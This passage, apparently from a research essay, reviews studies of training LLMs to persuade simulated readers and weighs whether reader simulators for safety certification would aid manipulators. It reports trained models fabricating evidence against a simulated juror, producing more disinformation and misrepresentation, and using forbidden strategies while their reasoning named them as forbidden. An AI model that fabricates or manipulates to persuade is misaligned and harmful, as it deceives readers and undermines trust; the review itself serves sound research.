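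Cheng and You turned this idea into a game between two LLMs, a sender and a receiver. The sender argues for a claim taken from one of four collections of human arguments, such as online debates. The receiver rates its stance on the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the sender is rewarded for raising that rating. Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2 3B as the sender, with the larger Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver.

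Over three rounds of argument, the sender moved the receiver by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after. In a single round, the change was negligible, from −0.01 to 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, moved the receiver by 1.27 points over three rounds without this training, so a manipulator might gain more by switching to a better model than by training a weak one.

Training also improved the sender's results against receivers it had not practised on. Its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points against a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 against a Qwen model. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the sender had not merely learned to exploit one receiver. But the choice of receiver can matter more than the training. Even the untrained sender moved the Mistral model more than six times as far as the Llama model, so at least one of these models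 must mispredict how far it would move people.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge the simulation, but did not try to persuade them. The participants read 149 transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 argued with the Llama receiver, and assessed the receiver's decisions. Their judgments suggested that the receiver's decisions changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

A manipulator might reduce the dependence on one receiver by training against several kinds of reader. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with equations from psychology and economics that describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. One equation describes a cautious reader who moves only part of the way:

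new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

Suppose that a juror starts with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt and the evidence justifies 60%. If χ is 0.4, the juror ends at 40%. Another equation, Grether's α-β model, can describe a reader who neglects the starting point:

new odds = (strength of the evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

Here the juror's old odds are 1 to 9, and evidence that multiplies them by 13.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. This is the Bayesian result, with α and β both equal to 1. If α is 0.5 instead, the old odds count as 1 to 3, and the same evidence raises the juror's probability to 82%.

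Large LLMs, but not small ones, could imitate these rules when Cheng and colleagues described them in a prompt. Extra training reduced the small models' errors. Small senders trained on a mixture of these simulated readers then changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only on Bayesian readers. The advantage held when the reader was GPT-5-mini, another LLM. The gain is modest and was measured on simulated readers, but the method requires no new data on people.

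### Deception as a by-product of competition

The reward in these games never depends on whether the sender's message is true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competing for an audience affects models' honesty. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personas. Each simulated person compared two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one of the messages.

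El and Zou tried two ways of learning from this feedback. One trained the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts, which could help it learn what made a message convincing. The trained and untrained models then competed for the same simulated audience, where a score of 50% would mean no improvement. A separate LLM checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article, and human evaluators validated these checks. The table shows the results for text feedback.

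| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
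| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Across all these measures and both training methods, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed an increase. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became less often false even as they became more popular with the simulated audience.

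The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. The paper's abstract also combines figures from different models and training methods. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the rise from Qwen trained with the simpler method. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% with text feedback. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the training method that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

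### Fabricated evidence in a simulated courtroom

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The study used 1,221 cases based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. An LLM acting as prosecutor argued for conviction in three turns, and another LLM acting as juror reported its probability of convicting after each turn. Every case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that had no basis in it. This is difficult in an open debate, where a speaker may bring in any fact.

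Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen models as prosecutors, with almost all of the reward depending on the change in the juror's belief. Against a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% belief in conviction, the smaller model's average shift rose from 49 to 86 percentage points and the larger model's from 37 to 86. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six, and the prosecutors became more coercive. The trained models also fabricated more than the untrained models when tested as an estate agent and a nutrition adviser, roles outside their training.

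An 86-point shift takes a juror who starts at 10% to about 96% after three short arguments. Few real jurors would change their minds that much, and some of the gain may come from quirks of the simulated juror. The trained prosecutors used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seem better suited to an LLM that must report its belief as a number than to a human juror.

To see why training had this result, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 simulated trials for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to believe and inventing facts were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Some acceptable strategies, including appeals to logic, were also in this group. The reward did not distinguish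 between acceptable and misaligned strategies, so training could favour whichever was easiest to discover.

The prosecutor models did not always seem to recognize their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from the trials and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Models further along in training labeled more of the same fabrications as true. Models also made more mistakes when they had to answer as the prosecutor. An advertiser who trains a model only to persuade may therefore get false advertising without asking for it, from a model that can no longer reliably identify its own falsehoods.

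Wei and colleagues then tried to reduce the models' use of misaligned strategies. Explaining which strategies were acceptable cut it by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Adding examples of acceptable arguments cut it further. But both improvements faded as training for persuasion continued, and the models kept using forbidden strategies even though their written reasoning correctly identified which ones were forbidden. Teaching the models to detect fabrications gave them nearly perfect scores on the detection test but barely changed their behavior in court.

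Subtracting points for every misaligned strategy worked better. It reduced the number of such strategies by more than half. When the two models had first learned from clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger LLM, the reductions were 72% and 61%. Coercion fell more than distortion did. The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. With the penalty alone, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 26% to 27% over training. Without it, the shift had grown by about three quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. When the models learned from GPT-5.4-mini before training with the penalty, the shift grew by 31% and 49%.

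The penalty depended on an LLM that audited each argument, and Wei and colleagues used the same model as auditor and juror. If the model misses the same flaw in both roles, a misleading argument could persuade the juror without the prosecutor losing any points. A company would also have to choose to use the penalty, even though it makes its model less effective at the task the company is paying for.

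### Which gains carry over to people

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. Participants saw pairs of sales pitches, one from the Llama model trained with text feedback and one from the untrained version, and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy the product. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, so the gain carried over to people. With 925 choices, the true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 59%. The study also measured stated preferences, which are a weaker outcome than purchases.

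This is the clearest evidence in these training studies that training on simulated readers produces text that works on real ones, but it covers only one model and one of the three tasks. The gains in the election and social media tasks were measured on simulated audiences, as were those reported by Cheng and You and by Wei and colleagues. The courtroom result is probably the least likely to be as large with real people, because the simulated juror had much more room to change its position than a person usually does.

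Experiments on people show that LLMs can persuade well without any such practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

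The AI systems were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. In the first two studies, they shifted opinions by 13.9 points more than the control conversation. Ordinary participants who tried to persuade others achieved 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After a further eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters achieved 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

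The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, though this is based on only 13 condition averages.

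Hackenburg and others had already linked the number of checkable claims to persuasion in a 2025 study in *Science*. The study also used a reward model, which scores candidate replies so that the AI can send the best one. This repeats the remedy company's search for the best text at every turn of a conversation.

The experiments on people also support part of what Wei and colleagues observed in their courtroom. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much participants felt their partner had lied or invented something. If a model learned to fabricate because fabrication persuaded a simulated reader, its fabrications might therefore work on real readers too. This evidence is correlational, however,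 because Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign some people to hear false claims.

Their fourth study measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

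Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely than others to donate when given another chance about four and a half months later.

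The simulated readers in the training studies, by contrast, answered right after the last message. A model trained on those answers learns to get an immediate response from readers, whether or not it lasts. Such a model would suit a seller who needs the reader to click a button once, but it would be a poor choice for a campaign to change opinions before an election a year away.

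## Whether a certifier needs the accuracy that a manipulator wants

A reader simulator becomes useful for manipulation well before it becomes useful for certification. A manipulator can benefit from a rough ranking of texts, but a certifier has to know how large their effects are and how often rare bad outcomes occur. One argument against building simulators for certification is that any model good enough to certify a text is also good enough to manipulate people with. This is mostly true of accurate models, but some forms of certification may not need an accurate model of the reader.

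### A worked comparison

Suppose a chatbot's answers about blood pressure change how much the average patient distrusts their tablets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The true effects of all the answers it might give follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points. An answer is harmful if it raises distrust by more than 1 point, so 69% of answers are harmless. The certifier passes an answer only if it has at most a 5% chance of being harmful.

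As in the formula for the selection gain, r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and z is a prediction's standard score. An answer with score z has an expected effect of r × 2 × z. Its true effect varies around that value with a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − r²), which is the simulator's remaining error. To keep the chance of harm at or below 5%, the expected effect must lie at least 1.645 of these standard deviations below the 1-point limit:

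r × 2 × z + 1.645 × 2 × √(1 − r²) ≤ 1

If r is 0.5, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.73 points, and the certifier needs a margin of 2.85 points. It can then pass only the answers with an expected effect of −1.85 points or lower, about 3% of the total. The table compares the certifier's pass rate with the gain of a manipulator who chooses among 100 answers to raise distrust.

| Correlation, r | Answers the certifier passes | Manipulator's gain |
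|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 6 in a million | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 points |
| 0.9 | 40% | 4.5 points |
| 0.99 | 61% | 5.0 points |

At r = 0.5, the manipulator gets half the gain that a perfect simulator would give, while the certifier rejects about 95% of the harmless answers. The few it approves are those most likely to increase patients' trust in their tablets, so a chatbot limited to them would sound like an advertisement. If harm meant a shift of more than 1 point in either direction, the certifier could not approve any answer until r reached about 0.97.

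A stricter limit makes the difference larger. If the chance of harm had to be at most 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers would pass at r = 0.5, compared with 17% at r = 0.9. The manipulator's gain would stay the same, because the manipulator has no limit to meet.

The certifier also has to know how accurate its simulator is. If the certifier assumed that r was 0.9 when the true value was 0.5, it would pass 40% of answers, and about 14% of those would be harmful. A manipulator who made the same mistake would still choose the same text.

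These figures assume normal distributions and a certifier that knows the mean and spread of the true effects. They also depend on harm being common. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points instead of 2, only 2.3% of answers would be harmful, and the certifier could pass them all without a simulator. The manipulator's gain at r = 0.5 would also fall, to 0.6 points. The chatbot could rewrite a refused answer and try again, which would take about 30 attempts on average at a pass rate of 3%. But retrying is a form of search, and like a manipulator's search, it would favour answers that the simulator misjudges.

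### What current simulators get right

Current LLM simulators are better at predicting the ranking or direction of effects, which is what a manipulator needs, than at predicting their size. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked the effects of messages well but overstated their size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports a similar result from simulating a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The LLMs reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied between models and did not consistently match those in people.

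Newer studies also find that simulated answers vary too little. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared LLMs with people on shopping decisions. Several models closely matched people's relative preferences among combinations of brand and promotion, with correlations above 0.85. But for any one combination, the models tended to repeat the most typical answer, while people's answers varied.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this narrowing in four public datasets. In one, the average simulated answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with the average human answers. But in three of the four, the simulated answers to a typical question had only 49% to 63% of the human standard deviation. In the fourth, a political survey, the spread was almost right.

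A certifier with this fault could miss most of the harm. Suppose a text leaves readers' average distrust unchanged, but individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and readers whose distrust rises by more than 20 points stop taking their tablets. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of readers stop. A simulator with 60% of the true standard deviation would predict 0.04%, and the text would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000.

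Further training can widen the spread of a model's predictions without making it better at predicting how individuals differ. In one dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised its spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting how particular people would differ from the average on particular questions. A certifier based on the trained model might get the number of vulnerable readers about right but be wrong about who they are, which would matter when it checked a reply to one person.

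Developers may not find such faults by checking whether simulated answers look like human ones. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this check with three LLMs and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realistic answers were only weakly associated with accurate estimates of the interventions' effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers could make the estimates worse.

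A certifier's developers would therefore have to compare predicted effects with effects measured on people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes such a procedure, in which researchers use an LLM's estimates only after the estimates pass tests against human data. The procedure does not cover safety-critical claims that lack independent validation on people.

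### Modelling people as a set of possible behaviours

A certifier could try to be safe without being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, without identifying the most likely one, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. Such a conservative model can overstate harm but not miss it, provided the set covers everything the person might plausibly do.

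For the man with the blood pressure tablets, the set might contain three behaviours: he ignores chatbots, follows their advice literally, or treats any bad news about his tablets as a reason to stop taking them. The specification allows a reply to raise his risk of stopping by at most 1 percentage point. The table gives invented figures for three replies.

| Reply | Ignores chatbots | Follows advice literally | Seizes on bad news | Result |
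|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can stop once your readings are normal." | 0 points | 40 points | 60 points | Refused |
| "These tablets can make you dizzy when you stand up." | 0 points | 0.2 points | 8 points | Refused |
| "Take your tablets at the same time each day." | 0 points | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | Passed |

The second reply is true and might prevent a fall. If only 2% of patients seize on bad news, the average added risk is less than 0.4 points, and a certifier with this information could send the reply to patients in general. The conservative certifier rejects it because one behaviour in the set breaks the limit, however rare it is.

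Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that engineers verifying device drivers and similar systems can usually model the surroundings as capable of more than they really are, because the boundary between the two is well defined. They expect the same approach to produce so many false alarms for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic that verification would be useless in practice. They want models of people to come with accuracy guarantees, and verifiers to account for the remaining uncertainty.

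*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) describes a similar choice between robust and informative models in research on robots that work with people. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) found that the models of people used in formal verification generally lacked support for uncertainty, and attributed this to the difficulty of verifying uncertain systems.

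In the worked comparison, the certifier with r = 0.5 already kept the risk within the limit by adding a large margin to every prediction, and it refused nearly everything. A certifier that allowed for a set of behaviours broad enough to cover the same uncertainty would probably refuse a similar share. The objection is right that certification can be safe without accuracy, but to let through most harmless texts, a certifier needs an accurate model or a narrower task.

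A conservative model would be less useful to a manipulator than an accurate one. If it marks almost every text as potentially harmful, it ranks poorly which texts work. But each behaviour in the set simulates one kind of reader. Someone who ran them separately could find the text that most affects a reader who seizes on bad news, though not how many such readers there are or who they are. To reduce refusals, developers would have to remove behaviours that real people do not show, which requires data about people and makes the model more like the accurate simulator that a manipulator wants.

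### Certifying less

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. A certifier's model could therefore predict only one kind of harm, such as whether a reader will stop taking prescribed medicine. That model would be of little use to someone trying to sell a car or win an election, but it would still help a company selling a herbal alternative to the medicine.

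This protection weakens as the list of harms grows. A general chatbot discusses money, politics, health and relationships, and a developer would need a separate model for each kind of harm in each area. Together, these models could cover much of what a general reader simulator does, and anyone with access to all of them could choose the one that suited their purpose.

Restricting the form of the output offers a manipulator much less. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and adds proven statements to a library. They also discuss a system that translates programs between programming languages, where the main requirement is that the new program does the same thing as the old one. Neither specification refers to what a reader will come to believe, so certifying either system doesn't require a reader simulator.

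A medical service could use the same idea by limiting its chatbot to three replies, such as "continue as you are", "see your doctor this week" and "call an ambulance". Doctors could check the wording once, but someone would still have to verify that the chatbot chose the right reply for each patient. In the worked comparison, a manipulator with r = 0.5 choosing from only three texts would gain about 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 points when choosing from 100. But the chatbot could not explain anything to a patient or answer an unexpected question, which is much of what people want from a chatbot.

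### Testing on people

A developer can also measure people's responses instead of predicting them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their view of a policy, divided money between two funds or rated two food supplements. After discussing the choice with the model or reading cards that favoured one side, they answered again.

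The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy. For one group of participants, they told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. For another, they didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive. Participants could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious because the researchers considered it indefensible to cause real harm.

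The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned against the goal changed sides.

| Subject | Read cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. In health, it changed more minds than the cards did only when told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health, and note that the health cards were unusually persuasive.

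The policy studies also tested whether manipulative language predicts success. An LLM that checked the transcripts flagged a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet participants changed their minds at similar rates in both cases. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an out-group with more. A filter that counted manipulative tactics would therefore poorly predict whether a conversation changes minds, but it could still enforce a rule against manipulation itself, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as harmful even when it fails. However, the LLM checker agreed with people on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

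Results from one setting did not carry over reliably to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer seeking a certificate for health advice in India therefore could not rely on a trial about finance in the UK.

Trials also need many people when the permitted risk is small. To show with 95% confidence that a text harms at most 1 reader in 1,000, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 readers and find that none came to harm. That is nearly as many people as Google DeepMind assigned to each of its three conditions across all nine studies. A trial of that size might be worthwhile for a leaflet that millions will read. But a chatbot writes new text in every conversation, so a trial can estimate how it behaves on average but can't certify each reply in advance.

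Simulated participants would not reduce these numbers much. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by LLMs. At best, the combined data were as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Simulated participants can also change what a trial measures. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with LLMs, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, up from 30.3% with people.

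A trial's results help a manipulator only with the few texts or instructions it tested. The transcripts may be more useful, because they record what people read and how their views changed, which is the data needed to train a reader simulator. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release their data to support further research. Publishing such data helps independent researchers check the results, but the data from a long series of trials could give a manipulator a training set that no single trial would provide.

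### What a simulator adds to existing tools

Manipulators can already find out which messages work. In an A/B test, a company sends different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compares the responses. General LLMs can also rank messages before anyone sends them, as GPT-4 did with vaccine posts at a correlation of about 0.5. A certifier's simulator adds harm only to the extent that it helps manipulators more than these tools already do.

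We can roughly estimate that difference with the worked comparison. Suppose a manipulator can write 1,000 texts whose effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and can measure the effects of ten of them perfectly in an A/B test. The table shows the expected gain over a text picked at random.

| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| A/B test of ten random texts | 3.1 points |
| General LLM with r = 0.5, no test | 3.2 points |
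| General LLM picks ten texts, then an A/B test | 5.3 points |
| Certifier's simulator with r = 0.99, no test | 6.4 points |

The certifier's simulator adds about a fifth to the gain for a manipulator who can already run A/B tests, and doubles the gain for one who can't. Real A/B tests have errors, so they would achieve less than the table suggests, and the simulator would add more. A simulator is also faster than a test, and it is private, whereas people who receive test messages may complain or alert a journalist. A manipulator also can't use an A/B test to choose a message that only one person will ever receive.

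Large platforms probably gain the least from the simulator, since they can learn directly from their users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work by YouTube and Meta on using reinforcement learning to train recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees. Smaller groups without an audience to test on have more to gain, so the added harm depends largely on whether they can get the simulator.

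### Using the same model for defence

Carroll and colleagues show how a model of users could also protect them. A recommender trained to keep people engaged for as long as possible has an incentive to change what they like, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues propose that a platform predict these changes before it releases a new recommender, and train the recommender to avoid unwanted changes.

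Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what a platform showed its users and what the users chose. The network learns to predict how users' preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender. The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with the users' initial preferences, and with how those preferences would develop if the platform showed random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

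The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They trained two recommenders, using the learned model as a practice environment. They rewarded the first only for engagement, and the second also for recommending items that users would have valued under the two reference points. The second scored 5.48 on engagement, compared with 6.40 for the first. But when they added the scores on the two reference points, the second's total was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the first.

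The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, with estimated totals of 7.17 for the first and 15.15 for the second, but its estimate for the first was inaccurate. A platform using the model to choose the better recommender would have chosen correctly, but a certifier that required a total of at least 7 would have approved the one that manipulated users. A defender who only has to choose the less harmful of two options can therefore tolerate the same errors as a manipulator, and could start using a simulator long before it is accurate enough for certification.

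Like other conservative methods, this defence can penalise harmless changes, such as a new interest that a user is glad to have found, because neither reference point includes them. Carroll and colleagues also had to assume a formula for how people choose among the items they see, and they deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation. They expect real users to change in more complicated ways, partly because preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and modelling those changes might require much more data.

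## What a model of one particular reader adds to persuasion

A certifier needs models of individual readers because a text that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a few. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about wine with "A glass with dinner won't do you any harm." Someone who gave up drinking last month after years of addiction could take this as an excuse to relapse. A remark that neighbours notice more than people think could feed a delusion of being watched, and a cheerful message about Mother's Day could distress someone whose mother has just died.

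The table gives invented figures for the reply about wine, if a million people read it.

| Readers | Number | Risk of harm | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently gave up drinking after an addiction | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| All readers | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | About 600 |

With no information about the reader, a certifier predicts a risk of 0.06%, so the reply passes a limit of 1 in 1,000. But the risk to a recovering drinker is 10%, which is 100 times the limit. A certifier that could identify these readers could withhold the reply only from them. This would prevent 500 of the 600 cases expected per million readers and inconvenience 0.5% of readers. If it couldn't identify them, it would have to withhold the reply from everyone to prevent those 500 cases.

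A message can also harm some readers even if its average effect is positive. If a message about grief raises the mood of 95% of readers by 2 points out of 100 and lowers the mood of the other 5% by 30 points, the average mood rises by 0.4 points.

In the wine example, the certifier needs only one fact about the reader. But which fact will matter for the next text is unpredictable, so a general chatbot would need a fairly broad model of each person. The certifier would also make mistakes. If it recognises 80% of the recovering drinkers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it sends the reply to the 1,000 recovering drinkers it missed, estimating their risk at about 0.02% when it is still 10%.

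### When personal data should help a persuader

Whether personal data help a persuader depends on how much people differ in which texts move them. Suppose a text's effect has a shared part, which is the same for every reader, and a personal part, which depends on how well the text suits this reader. Let σₛ and σₚ be the standard deviations of the two parts across texts, and rₛ and rₚ the correlations between the simulator's predictions and the true values. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, and the persuader gives each prediction the weight its accuracy deserves, the selection gain becomes:

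selection gain = m(n) × √(rₛ² × σₛ² + rₚ² × σₚ²)

A simulator of the whole population can't predict the personal part, so rₚ is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table shows the gain from choosing among 100 texts when σₛ is 2 points and rₛ is 0.5.

| Spread of the personal part, σₚ | No personal data | rₚ = 0.25 | rₚ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5 points | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
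| 2 points | 2.5 points | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 points | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

Personal data add little if people respond to texts in similar ways, or if the simulator predicts their differences poorly. Both may be true of political messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that political messages usually sway different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. GPT-4 predicted group differences only weakly in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues.

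### Targeted political messages

Microtargeting means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups using data about them. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured its benefits in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), without using an LLM to write the messages. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first tested video adverts about a US citizenship bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They then trained a model on the responses and used it to choose adverts for new participants, much as a persuader would use a reader simulator. Of the more than 5,000 people in this second phase, some saw an advert chosen for them, while others saw the advert that had worked best overall, a random one or none.

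Choosing adverts by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing further. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, quotes the paper's conclusion that targeting different people with different issues did no better than sending everyone one pretested advert. Such targeting did clearly beat sending adverts without testing or targeting.

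Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write each participant a new message of about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. The 8,587 American participants had first reported ten characteristics, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 received between one and nine of their true characteristics for some participants, and false characteristics or none at all for others. A control group read no message.

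| Information given to GPT-4 | Gain in support over the control group |
|---|---|
| True characteristics | 4.83 points |
| False characteristics | 3.12 points |
| None | 6.20 points |

The general message did best, though its lead over the accurately targeted one could be due to chance. On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the targeted messages did significantly worse than the general ones. Giving GPT-4 nine characteristics of the reader instead of one made no significant difference.

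Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or stereotyped them. A persuader with those faults would be more persuasive if it ignored the reader's profile.

### Messages matched to personality

Personality may be more useful than demographics for tailoring messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write messages for people with particular traits, values or motivations. The prompts were short, such as a request for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant.

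Most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. For example, extraverts preferred the extraverted iPhone advert to the introverted one. Such results show that a matching message can beat a mismatched one, but a persuader could avoid the mismatch just as well by sending everyone a good general message.

The last sub-study did compare personalised adverts with general ones. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and had ChatGPT write adverts aimed at each person's most distinctive trait. They then compared responses to the first advert each person saw. People who read a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read a general one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, the differences were smaller and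 could be due to chance.

These results are ratings and stated prices, and no participant bought a trip. In an earlier sub-study where each participant saw only one advert per topic, matching improved the ratings but did not significantly raise the amount people said they would pay or donate. The first part of *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used ratings, and people rated real Facebook political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their openness to experience. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes such ratings from changes in attitude. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which an AI system's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

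Telling people that they are being targeted may not protect them. Matz and colleagues found that disclosing that an AI had written the adverts for different personalities did not significantly change the effect of matching. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*) found that pop-up warnings on political adverts did not eliminate the advantage of targeting.

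Newer evidence on donations is mixed too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of reader did worse than general appeals in both studies. A persuader with a poor model of the reader can therefore be less persuasive than one who sends a general message.

### Personal data in a debate

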